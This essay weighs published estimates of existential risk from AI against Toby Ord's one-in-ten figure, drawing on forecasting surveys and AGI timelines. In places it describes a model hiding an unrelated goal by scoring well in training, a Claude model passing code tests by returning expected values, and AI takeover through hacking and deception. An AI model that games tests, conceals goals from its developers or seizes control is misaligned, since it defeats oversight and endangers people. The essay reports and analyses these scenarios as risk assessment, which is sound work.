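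Shah answered that in 2020 everyone was dealing with other people through a laptop screen. He also said that if intelligence isn't the ability that lets an agent dominate, future AI might be superhuman at whatever ability does. This reply is hard to reject because Fodor, in his first step, defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans in essentially all activities, which include persuading and organising people. A better reason for a low number is that one AI would face many others, and Shah gave this step only 5% for that reason.

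Fodor's strongest objection was to the third step. He noticed that Ord presents reinforcement learning as one leading route to AGI but then argues as if every AGI would maximise a reward. Humans often settle for an outcome that is good enough, or act from habit, and an AI might do the same. Shah accepted this criticism, although he thought there were better arguments for expecting AI to seek power. Ord conceded much the same point in 2024, when he said that the classic scenario "doesn't directly apply" to language models. Fodor himself expected researchers to simulate a whole human brain before they built AGI by other means, and to give the simulation values by raising it like a child. So far, though, language models have come much closer to general ability than brain simulations have.

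Fodor's last step is the weakest. He argued that an AI that ruled over humanity might change its values, as people do, and so might not rule badly forever. He admitted that this doesn't help if everyone is dead. To give the step 10%, he therefore had to believe that a hostile AI in control of the planet would probably spare humanity and would probably give up control later. Shah put the chance of such a change below 1%.

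| Step | Fodor | Shah, one dominant AI | Shah, many AIs acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is built this century | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| AI gains the power to dominate | 10% | 5% | 10% for both steps |
| AI has a reason to dominate | 10% | 30% | (included above) |
| The outcome is permanent | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Product | 0.05% | about 1% | about 8% |

Replacing only Fodor's last number with Shah's multiplies Fodor's total by ten. Shah thought the case in the right-hand column was the one that mattered, and it gives nearly the same answer as Ord. Fodor asked readers not to take his numbers very seriously. Splitting an event into steps makes it easy to produce a small total, because someone who is moderately doubtful about each step ends up nearly certain that the event won't happen.

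Someone who finds Fodor persuasive should still allow for the chance that he is wrong. If they give Fodor's reasoning a 90% chance of being right and Ord's 10%, they should estimate the risk at about 1%, which is twenty times Fodor's figure. A similar dispute arose among readers of Ord's 2024 talk. Vasco Grilo wrote that he had stopped deferring to Ord because his own estimate of the yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war was more than 800,000 times lower than Ord's estimate of existential risk from the same cause. Another reader objected that giving almost any weight to a less confident model would produce an estimate far higher than Grilo's. Grilo replied that a model deserves less weight if its predictions are implausible. That is true, but dismissing Ord's view of AI entirely would take great confidence.

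In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argued that properly accounting for uncertainty makes low-risk worlds more likely than people had believed. A simple example reproduces the effect. Suppose catastrophe requires three steps, and each has a probability of either 90% or 10%, with both values equally likely. The risk is then below 10% in seven of the eight possible cases, but it is 73% in the eighth, which brings the average to 12.5%. Most possible worlds can therefore be fairly safe even when the average, which is the probability to act on, is high. Since Ord describes his 10% as an average over a broad range, he could accept the claim about low-risk worlds and keep his estimate.

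### The classic arguments and the burden of proof

Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, was closer to Ord's circle than Fodor was. In 2020 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 0.1–1%. He had lowered his estimate about tenfold after re-examining Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's classic arguments.

Those arguments often involve one system leaping far ahead of all others, but Garfinkel thought advanced AI would more likely arrive gradually, leaving time to notice and correct faults. They also rest on the claim that most possible goals would bring a powerful machine into conflict with people. He did not think this was much evidence about the goals engineers would produce, because engineers don't choose goals at random, and the training that makes a system capable also shapes its goals. Both doubts concern the conditional risk.

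Michael Aird, who kept a database of published estimates, told Garfinkel that only Fodor's was lower. Another reader suggested, as a rule of thumb, that people convinced by the classic arguments should put the risk at about 10%, and those who reject them but still expect AI to become very powerful should put it at about 1%. Garfinkel found both numbers reasonable but added that someone fully convinced might go well above 10%. He believed Ord had reached his figure by weighing different views.

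Garfinkel thought even a 0.1–1% risk was more than high enough to justify a lot of work, and in 2020 Ord did not regard a critic who put the risk at one in a hundred as very far from him. If Ord had put the risk from AI at 1%, it would still be ten times his figure for nuclear war or climate change, but lower than his figures for engineered pandemics, other human-made risks and unforeseen human-made risks. His total for all existential risks would drop from one in six to about one in ten.

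Fodor had a good answer to the suggestion that such differences hardly matter. Ord's claim that humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous period that cannot last depends on the size of the risk. Lowering the AI estimate alone does not refute this claim, because a risk of one in ten per century is still unsustainable. Fodor also had to lower the estimate for engineered pandemics, and his figure was roughly 10,000 times lower than Ord's.

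The philosopher David Thorstad argues in his blog series "Exaggerating the risks" that many estimates of existential risk are too high, beginning with Ord's estimate for climate change. In a podcast interview, *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, he discussed several more general objections. Some of them concern the value of reducing a risk more than its size. If humanity faced a one-in-six risk in every century forever, it could expect to survive only about five more centuries. Making this century safe would then gain much less than people suppose, unless later centuries were going to be safer anyway. This objection would apply even if the one-in-ten estimate were correct.

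Thorstad's other objections do bear on the estimate. He has written a paper against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving machines would rapidly become far more intelligent than people. If he is right, self-improvement is a less likely route from a large criminal network to power over everybody, though Ord also suggested new weapons and the manipulation of leaders.

In the same interview Thorstad took up the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which Ord had refused to apply to AI. The evidence needed to reach a conditional risk of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone who starts at 5%, the bottom of the range Ord found reasonable, needs evidence that is about five times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. For someone who starts at one in a thousand, the evidence must be about 250 times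 as probable. Ord's comparison with the rise of humans might be strong enough evidence for the first person, but hardly for the second.

So two people can agree about the strength of every argument in the chapter and still reach very different estimates. Fodor starts low because people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. That record is less informative than it seems, because nobody would be left to record that a prediction of extinction had come true. It is better evidence against predictions of lesser collapses, which survivors could have recorded. The record matters little to Ord because AGI has no precedent.

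### The optimists' argument from language models

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in a late-2023 essay, "AI is easy to control", that the chance of losing control to AI is about 1%. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes them as calling this "a tail risk worth considering". Their argument concerns the risk if AGI is built, and it starts from how developers train language models.

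*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) had already made the central point by comparing developers' control over AI with people's control over children and animals. Parents cannot see or edit a child's brain and can only offer examples, rewards and punishments, yet most children grow up reasonably kind and absorb the values of their culture. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network. In a process called gradient descent, they choose a measure of good behaviour, calculate how a small change to each number would affect it, adjust all the numbers slightly to improve it, and repeat this many times.

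Belrose and Pope believe that it is very hard for an AI system to hide anything from gradient descent, because the calculation includes everything going on inside the network. If the system were secretly planning to kill people, the circuits devoted to the plan would not improve its behaviour, so training would tend to repurpose them.

They also think human values are easy to learn. Almost everyone in a society shares them and children pick them up within a few years, so they can't be very complicated. Language models could already judge the morality of complex actions. An AI that learned morality before it became powerful would want to stay moral as it improved, and each generation of controllable systems could help control the next. Developers can also reset a system's memory and repeat an experiment exactly, which psychologists cannot do with people.

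Belrose and Pope answer Ord's 2020 argument more directly than Fodor did. If they are right, designers do not have to write down human values or infer them fully from behaviour, because a model learns those values from text and training makes it act on them.

The most serious objection is to their claim about gradient descent. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a reply to the essay, describes a system that wants something unrelated to humanity and understands that it must score well in training to get it. It will score well, so training does not push against its goal. The hidden goal causes the good behaviour, so it is not idle circuitry. The reply accepts that a smart AI will easily learn what people value, but denies that this makes it care. Ord pointed to this gap between knowing and caring in 2024, and experiments on real models are a better guide to it than further argument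 about gradient descent.

Soares, in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, called access to a model's weights a reason for hope, but said that the slow pace of research into what they mean undermined that hope. Byrnes illustrated the gap between access and understanding with a model that reliably answers "apple". He said that a satisfying explanation of why it did not answer "banana" might take decades of work, whereas engineers can usually explain an aeroplane's odd behaviour much sooner. He added that neither the access nor the lack of understanding should settle anyone's view of the risk. He was right, because Belrose and Pope's case rests on being able to change a network, whether or not anyone can explain it.

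Sam Marks, in a comment on Byrnes's post, wondered whether the optimists and the people they disagreed with were thinking of the same systems. He was very optimistic about language models not much smarter than the smartest humans. He worried mainly about systems far beyond that level, and he could not tell whether the essay covered them. Ryan Greenblatt replied that he thought optimism about making good use of human-level models should carry over to those systems to a considerable extent. Much then depends on whether each generation of models remains only a small step beyond the last. Belrose thinks it normally will, because extra computing power brings diminishing gains, and she attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden jumps.

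Byrnes's larger disagreements concerned how future AI will be trained. He found many of the optimistic claims plausible for systems trained as language models were in 2023, but he did not expect the most powerful future AI to be trained that way. He had in mind systems that keep learning as they work, as brains do. Developers learn less from an experiment on such a system, because the system has changed by the time they use it. People can also keep a secret desire for years even as their brains keep learning, so learning does not always remove hidden goals. He asked Belrose and Pope to say openly that their essay would not apply to AI trained in a substantially different way. Their 1% estimate therefore depends partly on how future AI is trained, as does Ord's own good news about language models.

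Byrnes's other disagreement would remain even if alignment were technically easy. Somebody might still build an AI that single-mindedly pursued money, victory in a war or scientific fame, because they wanted those things and thought such a machine was the best way to get them. Others might do it out of curiosity, or because they thought it wrong to make minds that only serve. The outcome would then depend on whether well-behaved AIs could defend the world against the rest. Byrnes thought reasonable people could disagree about that, but he didn't think careful thought could lead them to a risk estimate as low as 1%.

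The 1% covers only a narrow kind of risk, as Belrose's own figures show. In the discussion under her essay, she put the risk from technical failures of alignment at 1–2%, and the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if governments managed to enforce a worldwide pause in AI development. She regards permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. She was arguing against a pause and did not expect one to succeed, so the second figure adds little to her overall estimate of risk. But a person can be confident that AI will do what its operators want and still worry about who the operators are. If Ord's one in ten covers the misuse of AI as well as misalignment, the optimists have answered only part of his estimate.

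### What the forecasters thought

Everyone cited so far was defending a position. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute took a more systematic approach by running a forecasting tournament, described in *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Over four months, 169 people, some of them experts and others superforecasters with a proven record of very good predictions, forecast a range of catastrophic and existential risks in four stages of deliberation. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

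*The Extinction Tournament*, an account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the tournament was designed in the hope that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring judgement, and the two groups would converge. They still disagreed after months of discussion. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, whose summary is machine-written, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%.

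These estimates are far below Ord's, but the question was narrower. It asked only about extinction, and Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was not claiming a one-in-ten chance of extinction from AI. It also covered a period ending about twenty years before his. If about a third of existential catastrophes from AI killed everybody, the experts' 3% would agree with his 10%. The superforecasters' figure is harder to reconcile with his, because for both to be right, fewer than one in twenty-five of these catastrophes could end in extinction. Their estimate is evidence for a lower risk, from people whose judgement had proved good on other subjects.

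Their judgement about AI has been poorer. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to a set of AI advances that later occurred. Forecasting stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither group had seen how the public would use a language model. Because the average covers only advances that happened, anyone who gave high probabilities would do well on it, and it cannot show that the experts were well calibrated. Still, both groups expected less progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it by more.

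That record is mainly evidence against their view of how fast AI would advance. A superforecaster who now expects AGI decades sooner could still believe that people would keep control of it, and the missed forecasts are little evidence either way on that question. But they do weaken the case for using the 0.38% figure unadjusted. It combines a judgement about whether dangerous AI will arrive by 2100 with a judgement about what that AI would do, and the forecasters have done badly on the only part anyone has been able to check.

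## The case that the figure should have gone up

Ord concluded in 2024 that the changes in AI had not clearly raised or lowered the risk. A critic can argue that the good news he cited was temporary, and that he left out the most important bad news, which was that AGI had come to look much more likely this century. If AGI is also coming sooner, people have less time to learn how to align it.

### Agents are what companies want to sell

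Ord had remarked in the talk that the new systems were not inherently agents. When he posted the transcript online, one reader replied that the industry was already trying to build agents. The AI company Anthropic had given its model Claude "computer use", the ability to look at a screen, move the cursor and type. The reader also recalled Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, naming agents as the next area for big gains, and expected "more bad news in this direction in the next five years".

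Ord had already allowed for this, but he put some hope in people's freedom not to build agents. The disagreement is over how much hope that freedom justifies when companies would lose money by using it. An agent can do a whole job, while a system that only answers questions leaves someone else to act on the answers, so a company that refused to build agents would have a less useful product than its competitors.

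Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this commercial argument in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that users want agents and that investors are excited about them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft built its 2025 developer conference around agents, and Google announced one that could learn a task from a single demonstration and then do similar ones.

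Yudkowsky and Soares also have a technical argument that doesn't depend on commercial incentives. They argue that longer tasks require a system to make more decisions by itself, so training on harder and longer tasks tends to produce initiative. Training also rewards any cheating that goes unnoticed, and they mention a Claude model that sometimes passed tests of its code by returning the expected values. If they are right, it would be hard to write a ban on agents that still allowed other advanced systems, which was one of the two routes Ord hoped for. Regulators would have to distinguish a very capable assistant from an agent, and ordinary improvements would keep turning the first into the second.

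The reader's prediction was easy to make, but it weakens one of Ord's reasons for optimism. If the leading systems are non-agents for only a few years of the century, those years lower the century's risk mainly through what people do during them. Anyone who had cut the one-in-five conditional risk because language models were not agents should reverse most of that cut. That brings their estimate back close to one in five but gives no reason to go higher, because Ord's 2020 scenario was already about agents.

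### Predicting people without becoming like them

The other piece of good luck Ord identified was that language models learn about human values from text. Yudkowsky and Soares think this gives much less protection than it seems to. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She does not become drunk by predicting them, or even by acting out a prediction. If somebody could keep adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would tend to keep her sober, because a drunk actress might confuse one drunk with another.

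Pre-training a language model is similar. The model learns to predict a huge number of writers, and the machinery that does this need not resemble what goes on in any one writer's mind. People do predict each other partly by feeling a little of what others feel. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works because all human brains share a basic structure, so each person can use their own as a template. A neural network starts with no such resemblance. They describe a chatbot's friendly behaviour as a mask over something unknown and not very human. They say that even a model trained only on the kindest things people have ever written might move its readers to tears, but the kindness "wouldn't be real".

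*If AIs are trained on human data* concedes that training on human text makes it more likely that something like a human concept will end up among the things an AI wants. It argues that this hardly helps, because caring about people in exactly the right way is a narrow target. Similarly, a million monkeys at typewriters are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than the complete works of Shakespeare, but both are extremely unlikely.

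The actress analogy is a good warning against assuming that a system is kind because it writes like a kind person. It is less convincing as an argument that the system's motives will be inhuman. Drunkenness would spoil the actress's work, so the pressure to predict well keeps it out. Kindness wouldn't obviously spoil anything, and a kind actress might predict kind people very well. The analogy therefore doesn't settle whether training produces kindness, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the further claim that nothing in training reliably would. The actress also has motives that come from her life outside the theatre, and it is disputed whether a language model has any comparable goals of its own.

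Yudkowsky and Soares's example covers only a system trained to predict text. Companies then deliberately train their models to behave in humanlike ways, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone who expects this to change the underlying model as well as its outward behaviour needs a separate argument. That is fair, but the example alone doesn't show what the later training does.

How narrow the target is depends partly on whether people can correct a near miss. They can if the system is still under their control, but if it isn't, humanity could lose its future because of the same near miss, even if the system cared about people enough to keep them alive.

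As with agents, accepting all of this only cancels a reduction in the risk, without raising it above its 2020 level. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is far higher than one in ten, as the title of their book makes clear, but Yudkowsky was already pessimistic before ChatGPT. Their view is more a reason to think Ord's figure was always too low than to think it should have risen between 2020 and 2024.

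### Sooner, and with less time to prepare

The date of AGI does give a reason to go above the old figure. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the existential risk field, surveyed the people due to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers shared. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone was using it yet.

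The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033. Nearly three-quarters gave it at least a 50% chance by 2035, and all of them did by 2045. In the survey of researchers that Ord had relied on, the average forecast didn't reach 50% until 2061. The summit's definition of AGI was also fairly demanding, since it included work on building sites and in restaurants. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only jobs done on a computer.

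Ord had assumed a 50% chance of AGI this century, so anyone who now thinks it nearly certain, and accepts his estimate of the risk if AGI arrives, should put the risk from AI close to 20%. Some people who expect AGI early are less sure than that. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, gave 2027 as his 10th percentile for the arrival of superintelligence and 2195 as his 90th. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, but his range shows that someone can take 2027 seriously and still allow for a very long wait.

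An earlier date also leaves less time for alignment. The old forecast left researchers about four decades from 2020, and Ord thought preparation might take more than two. The summit's median leaves them only seven years from 2026. In memos written for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talented people more than of money, and that shortage would be hard to fix in seven years.

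One way around it would be to have AI do the alignment research, as Ord had hoped a non-agent AGI might. Some of the memos described automated research as a workable strategy, while others expressed doubt that it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

Ord suggested that progress might pause near the human level, which would give back some time. Another reader of his talk asked for his evidence and said that the evidence they knew of did not strongly support a plateau. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord described another way to gain time. Companies were increasingly improving their models' answers by letting them compute for longer on each question, which made each use more expensive. A system that did human-level work for $10,000 an hour might change very little at first. Ord agreed with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that people could study such a system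 for some years before it became cheap enough to matter, though he did not expect it to stay expensive.

The summit survey allows a rough check on how much the lost time matters. Respondents who expected AGI earlier tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the expected date accounts for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. All the dates fell within an eighteen-year span, so the result is weak evidence about how the risk would differ between AGI in 2033 and AGI in 2090.

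### How the survey compares with Ord's figure

The summit's respondents also estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

The survey question behind the 25% median covered every cause, so the figure is more comparable to Ord's one in six for all risks together than to his one in ten for AI. The question also covered a shorter period, since Ord's century runs to about 2120. If his one in six were spread evenly over that century, about 13% would fall between 2026 and 2100, which is half the survey's median. Someone who kept Ord's estimates for all the other dangers and gave a total of 25% would have to put AI at about one in five, which is double his figure and roughly what his own conditional risk implies if AGI is certain.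 The median respondent therefore need not believe that AGI, once built, is any more dangerous than Ord thought in 2020.

"Disempowerment" is harder to interpret. One respondent did not count it as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on the future. Another put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Ord counts only outcomes that destroy humanity's potential, so some of the 25% may fall outside his definition. It is also unclear whether respondents counted a permanent dictatorship run by a few people with obedient AI. They were clearly worried about one, since 43 of the 59 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power. Respondents on average leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI.

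The chance of losing control to AI can be much higher than the chance of extinction. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote under the survey that he put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction, so a person can be far more worried than Ord about losing control and still put the chance of extinction below one in ten.

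Who was surveyed matters more than how the question was worded. People who put the risk at one in a thousand seldom work on reducing it, and the lowest answer in the survey was 5%. Fodor, Garfinkel, Belrose and the typical superforecaster would all have answered lower. One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them memos by central members of the same group, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many participants had probably answered before reading the memos, but that doesn't address the complaint about who was invited.

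Selection probably affected the dates as well, since someone who expects AGI in 2150 has less reason to attend. In a late-2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, half of the 50% dates for full automation fell between roughly 2045 and some time after 2120. Full automation is a harder standard than the summit's, and more than two years of progress separate the surveys, but the gap between their dates is very wide. The summit's organisers also asked people only what they believed in 2026, so the survey cannot show that their estimates of the risk had gone up.

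### What Ord could say in reply

Ord could point out that 25% is within the factor of three he had allowed for. A commenter on Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) read that factor as a statement about how far new information might change his estimate. Going from 10% to 25% changes the odds from 1:9 to 1:3, which requires evidence only three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

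This shows that the survey doesn't refute him, but it is a poor reason for leaving the figure unchanged. A range of uncertainty covers the values an estimate might move to when evidence arrives, so if the evidence has arrived, the estimate should move. Raising the AI figure to 25% and leaving everything else unchanged would also raise Ord's total for all risks from one in six to about three in ten.

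His better reply is that even if AGI is now nearly certain, the total risk from AI stays near one in ten as long as the conditional risk has roughly halved. In the 2025 interview he called training on human text "tremendously helpful", although he thought there was already evidence that companies would cut corners to win the race. Some of the summit's attendees believed that alignment could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour that reinforcement learning had brought out in recent models. Others thought current models were misaligned enough to be an existential danger if they were more capable. Informed people could therefore believe in 2026 that the conditional risk had halved, but this would require the benefits of training on human text to persist as developers move to agents.

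## The chance of AGI this century, and what an unchanged figure implies

Ord's 2020 calculation started from even odds that somebody would build AGI by about 2120, and he did not revise that figure in his 2024 talk. Most forecasts published since then imply higher odds. If they are right, either the total risk from AI is above one in ten or AGI is less dangerous than Ord thought.

### What forecasters expect

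The survey of machine-learning researchers that Ord used in 2020 has had four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. The main question was still when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2061 in the first round to 2059, then 2047, then 2042. The expected wait therefore shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the period when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

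A 50% chance after 18 years would grow to about 97% by 2120 if the yearly chance stayed constant. The real figure would be lower, though still well above one half, because some researchers expect a very long wait and their answers lower the average.

The other version of the question, which asks when machines could take over every occupation, gives a different answer, as it did in 2016. Researchers in the latest round put the chance at 50% only by 2098, which by the same rough method gives about 59% by 2120. The 50% date has also moved less steadily, from 2138 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap between the two versions. A reader who trusts the question about occupations can therefore keep the chance of AGI close to Ord's original figure, while one who trusts the question about tasks should put it near certainty.

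About 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and 1,580 of them remained after the team removed those it had contacted by mistake. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. There may also be a bias the other way. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies, who see new systems first, are underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew on.

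The most recent large survey of experts is more cautious. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

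If AGI comes before 2100, the experts think it is as likely as not to arrive by 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% some time in the later 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers.

The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. The organisation METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time an expert would need. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to 3.4 hours. METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. One software benchmark cannot show that the panel is wrong about 2050, but the forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament underestimated progress.

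Individual forecasters and prediction sites mostly give earlier dates. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Over one five-year period, the average wait its users expected had fallen from about fifty years to about five. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He allows for later dates partly because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything", and partly because some smart people seem to think AGI could take that long.

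Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI and one of the better-known proponents of longer timelines, has put his median for the full automation of remote work at 2045. In 2023, both men forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

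### Ord's own dates

Ord said in July 2026 that his median year for transformative AI was 2038. He uses the term loosely for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, and that at least doubles the pace of science and technology. He describes its arrival as the deadline for alignment. His 80% interval runs from about three years to about a hundred. He has put the chance of its arriving within five years at about one in five, and he couldn't rule out its arriving in nine months.

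Ord thinks such a wide range is the correct response to disagreement among experts. Anyone who gives a narrow range has to assume that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be closer to the truth, when in practice they are about half the time. Individual experts, including Kokotajlo, are also unsure.

Ord also has several reasons to think that AGI could be more than a decade away:

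- AI keeps going from poor to near-perfect scores on one benchmark after another, but nobody knows how many more abilities it has to master. Even if METR's trend continues exactly, nobody knows what length of task corresponds to AGI.
- Companies increased their computing power quickly in part by spending more and by switching existing chip production to AI. Neither can continue indefinitely, and new factories take years to build.
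- The largest recent gains came in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each answer and training can reward the correct ones. Most work offers no such check. An AI learning to run a café at a profit this way might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first.
- Progress may need new concepts as well as adjustments to existing methods. If computing power hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or middle 2030s, that would be a sign that something is missing.

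He also doubts that AI research done by AI will cause an explosion of ability. Even if it produced something extraordinarily intelligent inside a data centre, he says, the result would be like a brilliant graduate who still has to apply for entry-level jobs. It would lack the experience, relationships and trust that senior work depends on, and might need between six months and twenty years to acquire them.

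This argument is about when transformative AI will arrive, though people tend to hear it as a case for a low estimate. Ord's 80% interval leaves about 10% of the probability beyond its far end, roughly a hundred years away. The interval therefore implies a little under a 90% chance of transformative AI by 2120, even though he does not know whether to expect it in 2029 or 2090. He has not presented this figure as a replacement for the one in two, the first number in his 2020 calculation. If he accepts it, that number has almost doubled.

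### Different targets under similar names

Ord says that one common mistake in this subject is using the same words to forecast very different things. The table lists the forecasts by date, with what each requires.

| Forecast | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
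| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | 2032 |
| Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Ord, July 2026 | AI could take over the world, and doubles the pace of progress | 2038 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
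| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |

None of these is exactly what Ord meant by AGI in 2020, which was AI agents that outperform humans at almost every task. The AI Impacts question about tasks comes closest, but it adds a condition about cost and doesn't require an agent, so a large collection of specialised machines without aims of their own could satisfy it.

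The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work, but harder because a single profession that is hard to automate could keep it from being met for years. It also requires a commercial product, so even a dangerous system would not count if a laboratory kept it for its own use.

Alexander's date is for when AI gains an ability, and he expects a delay before that ability changes much. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will do half of all knowledge work within ten years of being able to do 90% of it. Whether the delay offers any protection depends on how a catastrophe would happen. An AI that seizes power by hacking and deception doesn't need employers to adopt it first. If people lose control by gradually handing decisions to machines, slow adoption gives them more time to notice.

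The milestone in Ord's 2026 forecast is the most useful one for estimating risk because it concerns the power to take over, which was the subject of the 2020 argument. It is also hard to measure, and one reader objected that people would argue for years over whether AI had reached it, as they already do over AGI. Ord agreed that the definition was vague but saw no precise one that would serve the same purpose. For example, a forecast about replacing 99% of remote jobs might depend on the last 1%, which people might keep for reasons of legal responsibility, and it would still not show how that date related to the deadline for alignment. His choice seems right for planning, though it means nobody will be able to score his forecast unambiguously.

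The definition of AGI matters because the chance that it arrives and the risk if it does can only be multiplied if both refer to the same event. A system that meets a more demanding definition is less likely to be built but more dangerous if it is. Multiplying the chance of meeting an easy definition by the risk from a system that meets a hard one makes the total too high.

In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems should count as AGI. Ord sets the bar a bit higher but agrees that the matter is debatable. Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists, while 3.9% said that nobody can ever build it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person,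 including tasks it was not originally trained for. Somebody who accepts that AGI exists in this sense should set its probability at 100%, but shouldn't then keep the one-in-five conditional risk, because Ord estimated that risk for something that could outmanoeuvre all of humanity.

### The arithmetic

Subject to those cautions, the next table shows the effect of a higher chance of AGI. The third column keeps Ord's conditional risk at one in five and gives the resulting total risk. The fourth keeps the total at one in ten and gives the conditional risk that would require.

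| Chance of AGI by 2120 | Roughly where it comes from | Total risk if the conditional risk stays at 20% | Conditional risk that keeps the total at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Ord, 2020 | 10% | 20% |
| 60% | AI Impacts survey, occupations | 12% | 16.7% |
| 80% | Forecasting Research Institute panel | 16% | 12.5% |
| 90% | Ord's 2026 interval | 18% | 11.1% |
| 95% | AI Impacts survey, tasks | 19% | 10.5% |

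The panel's 80% is for the period up to 2100, so its figure for 2120 would be slightly higher. Even certain AGI would only bring Ord's total to 20%, so anyone who puts the risk above 20% must think AGI is more dangerous than he did, or include risks he left out.

Keeping the total at one in ten means lowering the conditional risk from 20% to 11.1%, which takes less good news than the table may suggest. Those risks are odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 8, so the change requires evidence that is twice as probable if humanity will keep control as if it will not. Someone might reasonably think that the discoveries Ord welcomed in 2024, such as AI learning about human values from text, are evidence of that strength.

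It is unclear whether Ord himself thinks so. If his 2024 reassessment covered only the conditional risk, the greater chance of AGI should have raised the total risk to 16% or more. If it also accounted for that greater chance, he must have thought that AGI had become considerably less dangerous.

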